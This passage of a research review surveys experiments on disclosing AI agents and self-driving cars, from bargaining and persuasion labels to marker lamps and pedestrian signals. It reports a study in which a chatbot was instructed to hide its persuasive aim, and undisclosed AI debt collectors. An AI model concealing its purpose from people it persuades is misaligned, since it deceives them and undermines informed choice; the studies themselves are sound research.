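People who are told they are bargaining with an AI agent may keep talking to it but offer it less. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested this with 2,234 people in the United States. In groups of three, participants divided twelve points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen marked each opponent as "Human" or "AI", but all the players were human, and nobody knew their own label.

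In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 73p a round and players labelled Human about 88p, a difference of roughly 18%. A human-labelled player who faced one opponent of each kind opened by offering 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Other players also left AI-labelled players out of agreements slightly more often, but about 71% of the earnings gap came from the smaller shares AI-labelled players received when they were included. The gap showed little sign of narrowing over the ten rounds.

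The label mostly moved money from players labelled AI to players labelled Human. Every agreement divided the same twelve points, and players labelled Human earned more in mixed groups than in all-human groups, where they earned about 81p. Believing that an opponent was an AI therefore made a player richer, but it did not protect her from anything, since the supposed AI was an ordinary person with no special bargaining skill. Road users may similarly exploit a self-driving car if they learn that it will always give way.

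In half of the experiment, the instructions described the AI as acting on a human's behalf. The gap was then 14.8p, compared with 16p when they described it as independent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Someone who sends an agent to negotiate may therefore get a worse deal because the agent is labelled as an AI, even if everyone knows it represents a person. A real agent might bargain better than its user and recover some of this loss, but the experiment could not show whether it would.

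People do not penalise AI in every game. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports that, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot, exchanging messages once before play raised cooperation from 49% to 84%. It also reports that once players could communicate, they cooperated with the AI no less than with a human. The study replaced the human partner with an AI, so the chatbot's skill may have offset a penalty for being an AI.

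*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that the group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but whether the partner was labelled human or AI did not. However, players saw only anonymous totals for the group, so they could not have singled out the AI for worse treatment. The ten-point penalty from 2019 looks more like a feature of games where players can identify their partners but can't talk to them than a fixed effect of disclosure.

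### Trusting less

In a trust game, one player decides whether to entrust money to another, who then decides how much to give back. Participants in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) trusted a human 73% of the time and an AI 62% of the time. They also gave less back when an AI had entrusted money to them. They expected the AI to be less trustworthy and cooperative, and acted accordingly. That caution is useful if the AI would have kept the money, but otherwise both sides miss out on a gain.

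Questionnaires show a similar loss of trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in total. Disclosing the use of AI reduced trust because it seemed less legitimate, whether or not people already suspected that AI was involved.

People may rate an AI lower without behaving differently. In one study covered by the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people rated an adviser as less competent when told it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice, so the disclosure would not have protected them if the advice was bad. In other work in the survey, an AI label made arguments less persuasive, so the results on persuasion were mixed before the larger experiments of the last two years.

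### Labels that change nothing

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly told readers that the author was an expert AI model, that it was a human policy expert, or nothing about the author. On average, the message moved readers' support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this shift by about a tenth of a point compared with no label, and the data rule out an effect of more than about two points either way. The label also didn't change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

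Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, while only 31% of the unlabelled group thought an AI had written the message. So the label gave many people new information, but the messages persuaded them just as much. The messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which readers can weigh regardless of who assembled them. Older participants were an exception, responding about three points less to messages labelled as AI-written than to those labelled as human-written. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views, and labels may work differently on subjects people already argue about.

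A chatbot that argues back gives the reader less time to weigh the evidence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot about a policy in the last week of July, just before Article 50 began to apply. The chatbot argued for the policy and had instructions to hide that it was trying to persuade them. One group got no disclosure. Another saw an AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it. The third saw the same label with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

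| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the bot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label failed here because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, said so afterwards, and almost 30% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing a label. The instructions gave people new information, which roughly halved the bot's influence and made them think worse of the campaign behind it.

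*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also found that exposing an AI adviser's manipulative tactics reduced people's intended reliance on its advice by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. Their belief in its good intentions fell more, by about 0.84 standard deviations.

Halving a bot's influence protects people it would have misled, but it leaves people less well informed when the bot is right. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that governments might use such bots for honest public information. People can discount an argument sensibly only if they know someone is trying to persuade them, and the AI label did not make them more aware of the attempt.

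Neither persuasion experiment gave people a normal chance to leave. Gallegos and colleagues assigned each participant a message to read, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation. A voter at home who saw the label could close the window, just as the truck drivers hung up. The experiments therefore show that an AI label does little to reduce persuasion among people who stay, but not how many would otherwise have left.

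### Studies that changed the caller

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned a recruitment firm's 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters judged all the interviews and made the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer.

This result provides a good deal of evidence about AI interviewers but almost none about disclosure, because the trial did not compare applicants who knew that the interviewer was an AI with others who did not. In the trial's registration, Jabarian and Henkel describe what they varied as "who conducts the interview". The group with a choice is more relevant here, because those applicants had to know what they were choosing. Nearly four in five picked the AI, possibly for convenience, according to eWeek's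 *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, so people don't always avoid an AI when they know they are dealing with one.

The debt collection study by Choi and colleagues also varied whether the caller was an AI or a human. A Chinese consumer lender randomly selected a tenth of the larger debts owed by borrowers who had fallen behind for a second time. It randomly assigned half of these to AI callers until the fifth day after the payment was due and then to humans, and the other half to humans throughout. By day five, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money. After humans took over, the gap shrank to under one point by day 30 but never closed. For the next year, borrowers who had started with the AI were slightly more likely to miss each payment.

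On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to an AI than to a human, and those who did promise the AI were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within the first ten seconds.

The AI's synthetic voice was easy to recognise, so most borrowers probably knew what it was without being told. But the human callers could also converse more flexibly, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that flexibility from the effect of borrowers knowing they were talking to an AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports on another loan collector, whose undisclosed AI agents outperformed human workers by 49% to 94% when the emotion they displayed suited the situation. Concealment and better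 displays of emotion may together explain why these results differ from Choi and colleagues'.

Resisting the AI did not help the borrowers much. They still owed the money, and interest and late fees built up while they waited. For most of them these charges were small, with a median of 0.2% of the overdue amount. But a borrower who still had not paid after ninety days went into default, and the company reported the default to credit agencies.

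The table sets out what each of the main studies varied and what the response meant for the person on the other side.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Main response | Result for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Disclosure by the same bot | Leaving | Missed a loan, for better or worse |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | True and false labels | Less cooperation | Probably earned less, as did the partner |
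| Xu and colleagues | Disclosure and style of speech | Leaving | Saved time, with no clear loss of work |
| Godazgar and colleagues | Labels on human players | Lower offers | Earned more at the labelled player's expense |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Labels on the same text | No change | No protection |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | AI label; label with instructions | No change; half the persuasion | Protection only from the instructions |
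| Choi and colleagues | AI or human caller | Fewer promises to pay | Paid later, with charges |
| Jabarian and Henkel | AI or human interviewer | Most who could choose took the AI | More job offers |

### Is it prejudice?

Luo and colleagues attribute the collapse in loan sales to people's subjective view of machines, because the bots were objectively competent. On this reading, a disclosure law lets people act on a prejudice, which leaves both sides worse off. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare the situation to blind orchestra auditions, where a screen hides the musicians so that the jury judges only the playing. They are concerned about the lost cooperation and do not think people owe fairness to machines.

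The objection is stronger for personal agents, because a person bears the loss. Suppose a deaf woman uses a calling agent to book restaurants. If staff hang up whenever they hear "AI", she goes without a table through no fault of her own or her agent's. Godazgar and colleagues' results suggest it may not help her much if staff know the agent is acting for someone.

Still, the bots' skill at selling in Luo and colleagues' study doesn't mean they were good for the customer. Someone who learns that a company has automated its persuasion, and that the bot sells four times as well as a novice, has a sound reason to be more careful. She may also infer that the company doesn't consider the call very important, since it won't have an employee make it.

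Others want something the agent cannot do. In five of the seven sample calls that Xu and colleagues reproduce, the driver asks what the load pays, and each time the bot answers that someone else will discuss the price later. A driver who hangs up on hearing "AI" may have learned from earlier calls that the bot never gives the price. The debt-collecting AI sorted whatever borrowers said into seven categories and could never agree to wait beyond the end of the day for payment, so a borrower whose employer has just cut her hours would do better to insist on a human. In the job interviews, most applicants with a choice preferred the AI, but eWeek reports that technical glitches disrupted about 7% of AI interviews.

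Reasons like these weaken as agents improve, and people's reluctance seems to weaken with experience. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who wanted to share their feelings with a human but were assigned an AI were more likely to choose an AI the next time than people who wanted a human and got one. The drop in loan sales was also smaller among customers who had used AI before. If much of the penalty for disclosure comes from unfamiliarity, it should shrink as more people deal with agents, and hiding that the agents are AI would deprive people of the experience that makes them less wary.

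Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues acknowledge that concealment also raises a problem of consent. They argue that people themselves must decide whether to let machines pass as human. But a bot can't ask for permission during a call without revealing that it is a bot, so people would have to agree to the policy in advance.

A disclosure policy could tell everyone that any caller might be an AI, without saying which ones are. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* offers some support for this approach. When players did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI, their expected earnings were no lower than when both players knew they were playing with a human. Expected earnings fell only when people believed they were facing an AI.

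A general notice of this kind would not satisfy Article 50(1), and it would leave the truck driver unable to tell which callers can discuss the price. Whether a caller is an AI affects what he can get from the call. The jury at a blind audition, by contrast, wants the screen because it hides only things that are irrelevant to the music.

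## Signs that mark a vehicle as self-driving

A motorist who recognises a self-driving car still has to share the road with it, whereas a truck driver can hang up on an AI caller. She can only change how closely she follows the car, how quickly she passes it or how long she looks at it. Supporters of marking these cars hope that a mark will help her predict what the car will do. Others fear that it will distract her, or encourage her to push in front of the car because she expects it to give way.

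### A marked car on Maryland's freeways

The most detailed evidence from public roads comes from Maryland. In 2019, Jenness, Benedick and colleagues drove a 2018 Cadillac around a loop of freeways and recorded what nearby drivers did. They ran the experiment for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, which published the results in June 2026 as *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*.

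On some trips the Cadillac looked like any other car. On others it had the words "self-driving" and "automated vehicle" on its sides and rear, and a pod on its roof with an illuminated sign facing backwards. The sign read either "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF".

One researcher drove every trip, in one of two styles. In the automated style, the researcher kept to the speed limit, hid both hands below the wheel and used Super Cruise, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. In the manual style, the researcher kept both hands in view, drove at up to 5 mph over the limit and varied the speed slightly. The team made eight trips with each of the six combinations of sign and style. The sign was therefore often false, but pairing every sign with both styles let the researchers separate the effect of the words from that of the driving.

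A second researcher sat in the back behind tinted glass and watched 3,758 drivers pass in the lane to the left. Radar and a forward-facing sensor measured how closely other cars followed or cut in. A car counted as tailgating if it stayed less than one second behind for at least 20 seconds, and as cutting in if it entered the lane less than 0.6 seconds ahead.

In the table, p is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if the signs had no effect. The researchers treated values below 0.05 as significant.

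| What nearby drivers did | No sign | "Automation OFF" | "Automation ON" | p, either sign against none | p, ON against OFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the car for over two seconds | 35 of 1,200 (2.9%) | 354 of 1,246 (28.4%) | 404 of 1,312 (30.8%) | below 0.001 | 0.19 |
| Looked surprised | 1 of 1,200 (0.1%) | 49 of 1,246 (3.9%) | 88 of 1,312 (6.7%) | below 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Moved a lane further away while passing | 31 of 1,231 (2.5%) | 54 of 1,300 (4.2%) | 74 of 1,386 (5.3%) | below 0.001 | 0.15 |
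| Tailgated | 75 of 675 (11.1%) | 105 of 743 (14.1%) | 72 of 705 (10.2%) | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Cut in | 51 of 431 (11.8%) | 58 of 455 (12.7%) | 59 of 414 (14.3%) | not significant | not significant |

The signs attracted a lot of attention. Of every 1,000 passing drivers, about 29 took a long look at the plain car and 296 at the marked one. Earlier research links glances of more than two seconds away from the road ahead to a higher risk of crashing, so the signs may have made passing more dangerous. Drivers also took longer to pass, averaging 5.5 to 6 seconds with a sign and about 4.5 without. Twenty drivers waved or gestured at the marked car and people in 28 vehicles seemed to photograph or film it, while nobody did either to the plain car.

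Drivers did not clearly behave worse towards the marked car. They were nearly twice as likely to move a lane further away from it, which suggests caution. The differences in tailgating and cutting in could be due to chance, but the counts do not rule out a modest effect. The change in cut-ins could plausibly range from a fall of about two percentage points to a rise of more than five.

### Did drivers react to the words?

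A car covered in lettering with a pod on its roof would attract stares whatever the lettering said. Jenness and colleagues could not rule out that drivers were reacting to an odd-looking car, and they suggest a further test with unusual signs unrelated to automation. Comparing the ON and OFF conditions partly addresses this problem, because the car looked almost identical in both. If drivers behaved differently between the two, they must have read the sign and reacted to its meaning.

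Some drivers apparently noticed the sign, since more of them looked surprised when it read ON and fewer tailgated. The evidence on surprise is weaker than the evidence on tailgating, because the observer in the back seat knew which sign was lit and had to judge faces at a glance. The team had planned to have other researchers rate the drivers' reactions on video without knowing which sign was lit, but the cameras could not capture the passing drivers clearly enough.

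Radar measured the tailgating, so the observer's expectations could not affect it. But drivers tailgated the "Automation ON" car about as much as the plain car, and the "Automation OFF" car more than either, so the result does not show that drivers leave a car more room when it is labeled as automated. The result may also be due to chance, since the researchers ran more than thirty tests and one or two would probably come out significant even if nothing had any effect.

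Whether the automation was on made little difference to how much drivers stared. The share who took a long look was about 25 percentage points higher for the car with an "OFF" sign than for the plain car, and only about two points higher still when the sign read "ON". How the car was driven also mattered little. About 20% of drivers took a long look when the researcher drove manually and 22% when Super Cruise was on, a difference that could be due to chance.

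The results may not apply to city streets or to the present. The team drove only on freeways, in daylight and good weather, at a time when nobody was testing self-driving cars in the area. Most of the other drivers had probably never seen one. As drivers become used to self-driving cars, they should stare less, but they might also learn what they can get away with around them.

### Judging by the gap

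Pedestrians at the kerb have more at stake than drivers in the next lane, but a sign seems to have little effect on their decision to cross. In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, Rodríguez Palmeiro, van der Kint and colleagues (2018) led 24 people to believe that some of the cars approaching them were driving themselves, though a human driver was always in control. Neither the smallest gap in which participants would still cross nor the stress they reported differed significantly between an ordinary car and one with a static "self-driving" sign. Most participants had noticed that the cars looked different, so they had not simply overlooked the sign.

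Drivers at a simulated junction behaved similarly. *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), a pilot study by the British transport research company TRL, put sixty people at a give-way line facing a stream of twenty cars. The gaps between the cars grew from half a second to 6.5 seconds. Some cars had a roof sensor that identified them as self-driving, and on half the drives a rack made the sensor more conspicuous. All the cars moved in the same way.

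The more conspicuous sensor made no significant difference to the gaps drivers accepted, and drivers did not take smaller gaps in front of self-driving cars than in front of other cars. Most said they had judged the size of the gap and the speed of the traffic. One said "it's still the same gap" and compared the question to asking whether he had checked if a man or a woman was driving.

The TRL trial compared more and less obvious sensors, so it provides little evidence about the difference between a marked car and an unrecognisable one. Its drivers also described themselves as unusually patient and careful. They did accept slightly smaller gaps when 80% of the traffic was self-driving (4.42 seconds on average) than when 20% was (4.62 seconds). They may have responded to their impression of the traffic as a whole rather than to the particular car in front of them.

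A label also did little to help drivers understand a car in a simulator experiment at the University of Leeds. In *Do Drivers have Preconceived Ideas about an Automated Vehicle's Driving Behaviour?*, Li, Lee and colleagues had forty drivers meet an oncoming car where parked vehicles left room for only one to pass. A message told them either that the car was automated or that an experimenter was driving it, but software controlled it every time. The label did not change how safe drivers felt, how much they trusted the car, or how well they thought they understood it. They gave higher ratings when the car moved aside as it slowed down to let them through.

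### Trust brings some drivers closer

In a Chinese field test by Zhao and colleagues (2020), drivers who believed in self-driving cars followed them more closely than ordinary cars, sceptics kept further back, and drivers with neutral views followed both at about the same distance. The test had only ten drivers, but if the pattern holds more widely, marking a car as self-driving could make some encounters riskier without changing the average following distance.

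*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) summarises that test and reports a new one, run on a quiet Dutch road. Eighteen men drove their own cars and repeatedly met a Toyota Prius, which sometimes carried a "Self-driving" sticker and a fake sensor on the roof. A professional driver controlled the Prius in every run and tried to drive it the same way each time. Half the participants followed the marked car more closely than the plain one and half kept further back, with no significant difference overall. The satellite positioning was accurate only to about four metres, so some of this variation may be measurement error.

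At a junction, the participants accepted smaller gaps in front of the marked car than in front of the plain one. Each man indicated the gap by lowering his hand at the last moment when he would still have pulled out ahead of the approaching car. The participants also pulled back in closer to the marked car after overtaking it. Soni and colleagues point out that a driver following another car has to keep a safe distance himself, whereas one who pulls in ahead leaves it to the car behind to react.

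Midway through, some participants read that the self-driving car avoided risks and could accurately predict what others would do. They then indicated even smaller gaps. After overtaking, they pulled in an average of 1.3 seconds ahead of the marked car, compared with 1.7 seconds in the runs without this information. Others read that the car could not always detect its surroundings, and their behaviour did not change significantly. Practice could explain part of the first group's change, since the information always came before the last three runs with the marked car, but the second group had just as much practice.

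These men, like Walsh's driver in the fog, relied on beliefs about the car that they could not confirm from a sticker. They had also seen pictures of the marked car beforehand, so they knew what to look for. Strangers on a real road might miss a sticker on the car's side.

### Why people might bully a marked car

According to Ma and Zhang's *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* (2022), Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to model encounters between pedestrians and self-driving cars and concluded that pedestrians would take advantage of the cars' defensive driving. The reasoning resembles the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both lose badly if neither does.

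A simple version shows why a mark might matter. Let b be what a pedestrian gains by stepping out instead of waiting, c what she loses if the car hits her, and p the chance that it fails to stop. Stepping out pays if

(1 − p) × b > p × c, which is the same as p < b / (b + c).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that being hit is 99,999 times as bad for a pedestrian as waiting. She should then step out only if the chance that a car won't stop is below one in 100,000. Suppose also that human drivers fail to stop once in 1,000 times and self-driving cars once in a million. If half the cars are self-driving and she can't tell which, her risk is about one in 2,000, so she waits for all of them. If the self-driving cars are marked, she waits only for the human drivers and steps out in front of the self-driving cars. Without marks, she would keep waiting for every car until about 99% of them were self-driving.

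On this argument, pedestrians fear an unmarked self-driving car as they would a car with a human driver, and marking the car removes the protection this fear gives it. But pedestrians can't tell from the mark how reliably the car stops, and even a car that always tries to stop needs some distance to do it.

Not all of this behavior is bullying. A pedestrian at a marked crossing may already have the right of way, and if self-driving cars make her confident enough to use it, she benefits and their passengers lose a few seconds. But a driver who cuts across a self-driving taxi because he expects it to brake puts its passengers and the people in the cars behind at risk.

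### What people say they would do

People readily say they would take advantage of self-driving cars. Li and colleagues cite surveys in which people expressed a stronger intention to bully law-abiding driverless cars than to bully human drivers. One man in the TRL trial expected owners to be cut off constantly because "other drivers would feel you cannot crash into them". Another participant said he would pull out in front of a self-driving car if he was in a hurry and knew it would brake.

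Ma and Zhang asked 36 drivers to watch videos of traffic and choose what to do next, such as turning left across an oncoming car or waiting for it. The self-driving cars were purple and the other cars were blue. Aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of the purple cars, while defensive drivers treated both kinds alike.

Before choosing, the participants had followed the purple cars through several scenes and seen them drive cautiously. One car waited three seconds after the light turned green. The aggressive drivers therefore knew which cars were self-driving and how those cars behaved, as the game-theory argument requires. But they made their choices on a questionnaire, with no risk of a crash. The Dutch test has the same weakness, because the men only gave hand signals and never pulled out.

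### What they actually did

Simulators come closer to showing how people act on the road, although nobody can get hurt in them. In a German experiment by Trende and colleagues (2019), seventeen drivers who had learned that self-driving cars drive defensively were more likely to pull out in front of them when short of time. In TRL's overtaking task, drivers pulled out ahead of an approaching car in 9 of 120 drives when it was human-driven, 15 of 120 when it was a less conspicuous self-driving car, and 21 of 120 when it was a conspicuous one. This pattern fits the bullying argument, but four people accounted for 19 of the 45 cases, and TRL considered the numbers too small for a proper comparison.

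There is less evidence of bullying on real roads. The Maryland drivers did not cut in or tailgate significantly more when the car had a sign, and more of them moved away. Mercedes-Benz tested cars in the United States and Germany with lamps showing that they were driving themselves. In *ADS Marker Lamps*, Betz, Bohn and colleagues (2025) concluded that the lamps neither impeded traffic nor caused unnecessary risk. All five worked for Mercedes, which has been lobbying for rules that allow the lamps, so independent tests would be more persuasive.

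Ma and Zhang cite an analysis of crash records in which rear-end collisions made up 64.2% of crashes between self-driving and human-driven cars, but only 28.3% of crashes between human-driven ones. This could be because drivers crowd self-driving cars from behind, because these cars brake when the driver behind does not expect it, or because they have fewer crashes of other kinds, which would raise the share of rear-end ones. If unexpected braking is the main cause, a mark on the back might prompt drivers to leave more room, though the "Automation ON" sign in Maryland did not noticeably have this effect.

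People's behaviour probably differs from their survey answers because of inexperience with self-driving cars as well as bravado. Survey respondents imagine a car that always yields, but the Maryland drivers did not know how the marked Cadillac would react, so they were sensibly cautious. Their behaviour is evidence against the fear that a mark alone provokes aggression, but it does not show what drivers will do after a year of watching driverless taxis give way. Repeating the experiment in a city full of such taxis would be a better test.

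### Where the marks are legal

The industry has settled on turquoise instead of Walsh's magenta. SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle standards, recommended turquoise lamps in 2019 because the colour stands out from a car's other lights. The lamps come on only while the automation is driving, because a permanent plate would mislead people whenever a person took the wheel.

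When Betz and colleagues reviewed the rules in 2025, no country prescribed the lamps nationwide. Several places allow them:

- California changed its law to permit them. LegiScan's *CA SB480* (2025) records that the bill became law on 6 October 2025, and California DMV's *DMV Highlights New Laws in 2026* includes it among the year's changes. The state otherwise allows only white or yellow lights at the front of a car and red at the back.
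- Nevada granted Mercedes a permit for production cars, starting with the 2026 EQS and lasting until the legislature changes the law, as Electrek (2023) reported.
- Germany allows Mercedes to use the lamps nationwide for testing, initially until July 2028, according to Mercedes-Benz's *Automated driving in Germany* (2025).
- In China, Beijing and Shenzhen have local rules on the lamps. The government withdrew a draft national standard in 2024 and began work on another in 2025.

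California law requires a self-driving car to have an indicator in the cabin that shows when the automation is on, as the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 480 (Archuleta)* (2025) notes, but lamps that show this to people outside the car are optional. The committee thought the lamps would let pedestrians know not to look for eye contact from the person behind the wheel. But the only car it named as needing them, a Mercedes that lets its driver look away from the road, could drive itself only on highways, in daylight and below 40 mph, so few pedestrians would encounter it driving itself.

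The lamps have a more immediate use for the police and for the car's own driver. When an officer sees a man reading behind the wheel, a turquoise lamp can show that the man is not breaking the law and save him a fine. In *Erstellung einer neuen Regelung im Bereich Beleuchtung für automatisierte/autonom betriebene Fahrzeuge* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, Mercedes-Benz also argues that other road users can predict a car's behaviour once they recognise that it is driving itself. The Leeds experiment gives this little support, since drivers there understood a car no better when they were told that it was automated.

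A United Nations task force has been working on common rules since 2018, and its drafts still differ on whether to require the lamps. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a June proposal from an international group of vehicle-lighting experts, would make front and rear lamps compulsory. It would also forbid manual switching, so a driver could not turn them on to excuse using a phone. In September, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarised another proposal for steady lamps at the front and rear. These lamps are meant to help with social acceptance, traffic enforcement and the passage of emergency vehicles.

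A working draft from the same month, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, sets requirements for the lamps only "if fitted" and tentatively leaves countries free to ban them. Under such a rule, a pedestrian who saw no lamp on a car could not assume that a person was driving it, and she might wait for a nod from an occupant who was not watching the road.

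## Signals that tell people what a vehicle will do

An intention signal tells a pedestrian whether a car will stop for her in the next few seconds, whereas a turquoise lamp leaves her to judge that herself. She can use the signal without knowing anything about self-driving cars, just as she can use a turn indicator without knowing who is driving.

A false intention signal is also more dangerous than a false label. The "Automation ON" sign in Maryland was often untrue, and drivers mostly stared. But a pedestrian who wrongly believes a car is giving way may walk in front of it.

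### Lights, symbols and words

Most of the experiments use a light band, a strip of small lamps under the windscreen or around the car's body. A steady glow usually means the automation is on, and a slow pulse means the car is giving way. On some bands, only the section nearest the pedestrian lights up, and the light follows her as she moves to show that the car has detected her.

Car makers have also proposed symbols and text. For *Survey on eHMI concepts*, Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter collected 22 company designs up to September 2018 and asked people online how clear they were. Mercedes-Benz projected a zebra crossing onto the road, and Nissan put "After you" on a windscreen. Respondents generally found text the clearest. Among the wordless designs, they understood the zebra crossing well and the lights rather poorly. Many mistook a wordless design for a sensor.

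A tourist may not know the language of a text display, and anyone may struggle to read small letters on an approaching car. A light band avoids both problems, but people have to learn what its pulse means. None of these designs helps a blind pedestrian.

Colour can mislead too. Green on a traffic light means the person looking at it may go, but on a car it could equally mean the car is about to go. Bazilinskyy and colleagues describe a 2017 test in which a car showed green while waiting and red while moving, and participants read the colours the other way round.

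Designers also choose whether a signal describes the car's behavior or instructs the pedestrian. "Braking" and "Will stop" describe what the car is doing or about to do, and the pedestrian decides how to respond. "Walk" instructs her to cross. A pulsing light belongs with the descriptions, since its designers mean it to show that the car is giving way.

### Stepping off a second sooner

Four experiments with real vehicles help show when a signal changes what people do. In *Go Ahead, Please!* (Loew, Graefe and colleagues, 2022), 30 people, mostly students, walked a set route at the Technical University of Munich while other traffic passed. They thought they were testing satellite positioning. On the way they met a BMW whose driver was hidden under a seat cover. *From Visions to Reality* (Lau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used a Mercedes van with darkened windows on a closed track at the German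 Aerospace Center.

Participants in both of these studies actually crossed the road, while those in the other two only indicated when they would have felt safe crossing. In *Pedestrians' perceptions of automated vehicle movements and light-based eHMIs*, a Leeds-led team (Horn, Madigan and colleagues, 2023) asked people to raise an arm as a Jeep approached on a Fiat test track in Italy. The Jeep drove itself, with a safety driver on board. In *Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting With Automated Vehicles*, Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth (2022) had people hold down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross, in three sessions over five days.

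| Experiment | People | Approach speed | Did people know what the lights meant? | Effect of a light showing that the car was giving way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loew and colleagues | 30, with about 23 in the main comparison | 20 km/h | No | Set off after 1.41 seconds, against 2.3 with no light |
| Lau and colleagues | 43 | 30 km/h | Yes | Set off after 1.52 seconds, against 2.50 with no light |
| Horn and colleagues | 24, with about 20 in the crossing test | Up to 13 km/h | No | No significant difference from no light |
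| Joisten and colleagues | 21, with 17 in the analysis | 20 km/h | Yes | No significant difference from a steady light |

The times in the table run from the moment the vehicle began to brake.

The German Aerospace Center study compared an identity label with an intention signal on the same van. In some runs a light band glowed steadily, which meant only that the automation was on. Participants then set off after 2.66 seconds, slightly later than with no light, though the difference could easily be due to chance. When the band pulsed to show that the van was giving way, they set off about a second sooner.

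The light always began to pulse when the van was 27.5 metres away. The van sometimes braked at that distance and sometimes later and harder, at 20 metres. In the late-braking runs, the light therefore started about 0.9 seconds before the brakes. This head start does not explain the whole effect, because the pulse still cut the average from 3.06 seconds to 1.96 when the light and brakes started together.

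People who start crossing sooner do so when the vehicle is moving faster. At the planned rate of braking, the van in those early-braking runs would have been travelling at about 11 km/h when participants who saw no light stepped out, and about 18 km/h when those who saw the pulsing light did. It was also further away, roughly 14 metres instead of 10. This is safe as long as the van keeps braking.

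Participants rated the van's behaviour as less safe with the steady light (4.42 out of 7) than with no light (4.88). Lau and colleagues had taught them beforehand that a pulse meant the van would yield, and suggest that people were waiting for a pulse that never came. Once people have learned a signal, they also read meaning into its absence. A car that stops with a broken light, or an older car that never had one, may leave someone standing at the kerb.

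In Munich, a light followed the pedestrian to show that the car had detected her. It had less effect than the pulse. People set off after 1.71 seconds on average, which was not significantly sooner than with no light. A human driver can see a pedestrian and still drive on, and Loew and colleagues suggest that people needed time to work out what the car would do once they knew it had detected them.

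The Munich result is less certain than its averages make it look. The researchers had to discard the data from one of the two crossing points, and the car stopped on every run, so participants never had a reason to doubt it. Afterwards, 21 of 29 people said they had always felt well enough informed about what the car would do next. When they gave reasons, 16 mentioned its braking and 11 mentioned the lights.

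### Where the signal made no difference

The null result from the Fiat track has several likely explanations. The Jeep moved at little more than a running pace. When it was about 20 metres away, most participants were ready to cross before it had begun to brake, so a light signalling that it would brake added little useful information. They rated their confidence at around 9 out of 10 with or without the light.

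Participants also disagreed about what the light meant. When asked about the full pulsing band, they most often said that the car had detected them (13 of 29 answers). Only five answers were that the car was braking, and four were that it was safe to cross. Horn and colleagues had left the lights unexplained to see whether people would understand them. Their experiment is good evidence that an unexplained light on a slow car changes little, but it doesn't show that an explained light on a faster car would fail.

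Earlier field work had similar results. Clamann and colleagues (2017) found that a display on the vehicle did not make pedestrians more willing to cross, although participants said they would find one useful. According to Loew and colleagues, the displays influenced the decisions of only 12% of participants, and most relied on the vehicle's speed and distance. Lau and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Faas and colleagues in which a car approached at 30 km/h. People felt safer when the car had a light, but they did not set off significantly earlier.

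A signal can therefore make people feel safer while they still watch how the car moves. This benefit is modest and probably harmless. But the time savings in Munich and Braunschweig came from people who acted at least partly on the light, and those people would be at risk if it were wrong.

### Teaching people what it means

If people have to learn a signal before it helps them, they must be taught it or pick it up in the street. Liu and Hirayama (2023) tested the effect of teaching in *Pre-instruction for Pedestrians Interacting Autonomous Vehicles with eHMI*. In a closed-off car park in Japan, 32 people each crossed in front of a Toyota Prius twenty times, five times in each of four situations. In one situation, a man in what looked like the driving seat waved them across. In the other three, that seat was empty and the real driver sat behind mirror film on the other side.

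After stopping, the driverless car sometimes displayed "Ugokimasen", roughly "not moving". The message is vague, and a pedestrian might take it to mean that the car had broken down and its owner wanted help. After fifteen crossings, the researchers explained that the message appeared when the car had detected a pedestrian and stopped, and that two blinks meant the car was about to leave. They also gave a demonstration.

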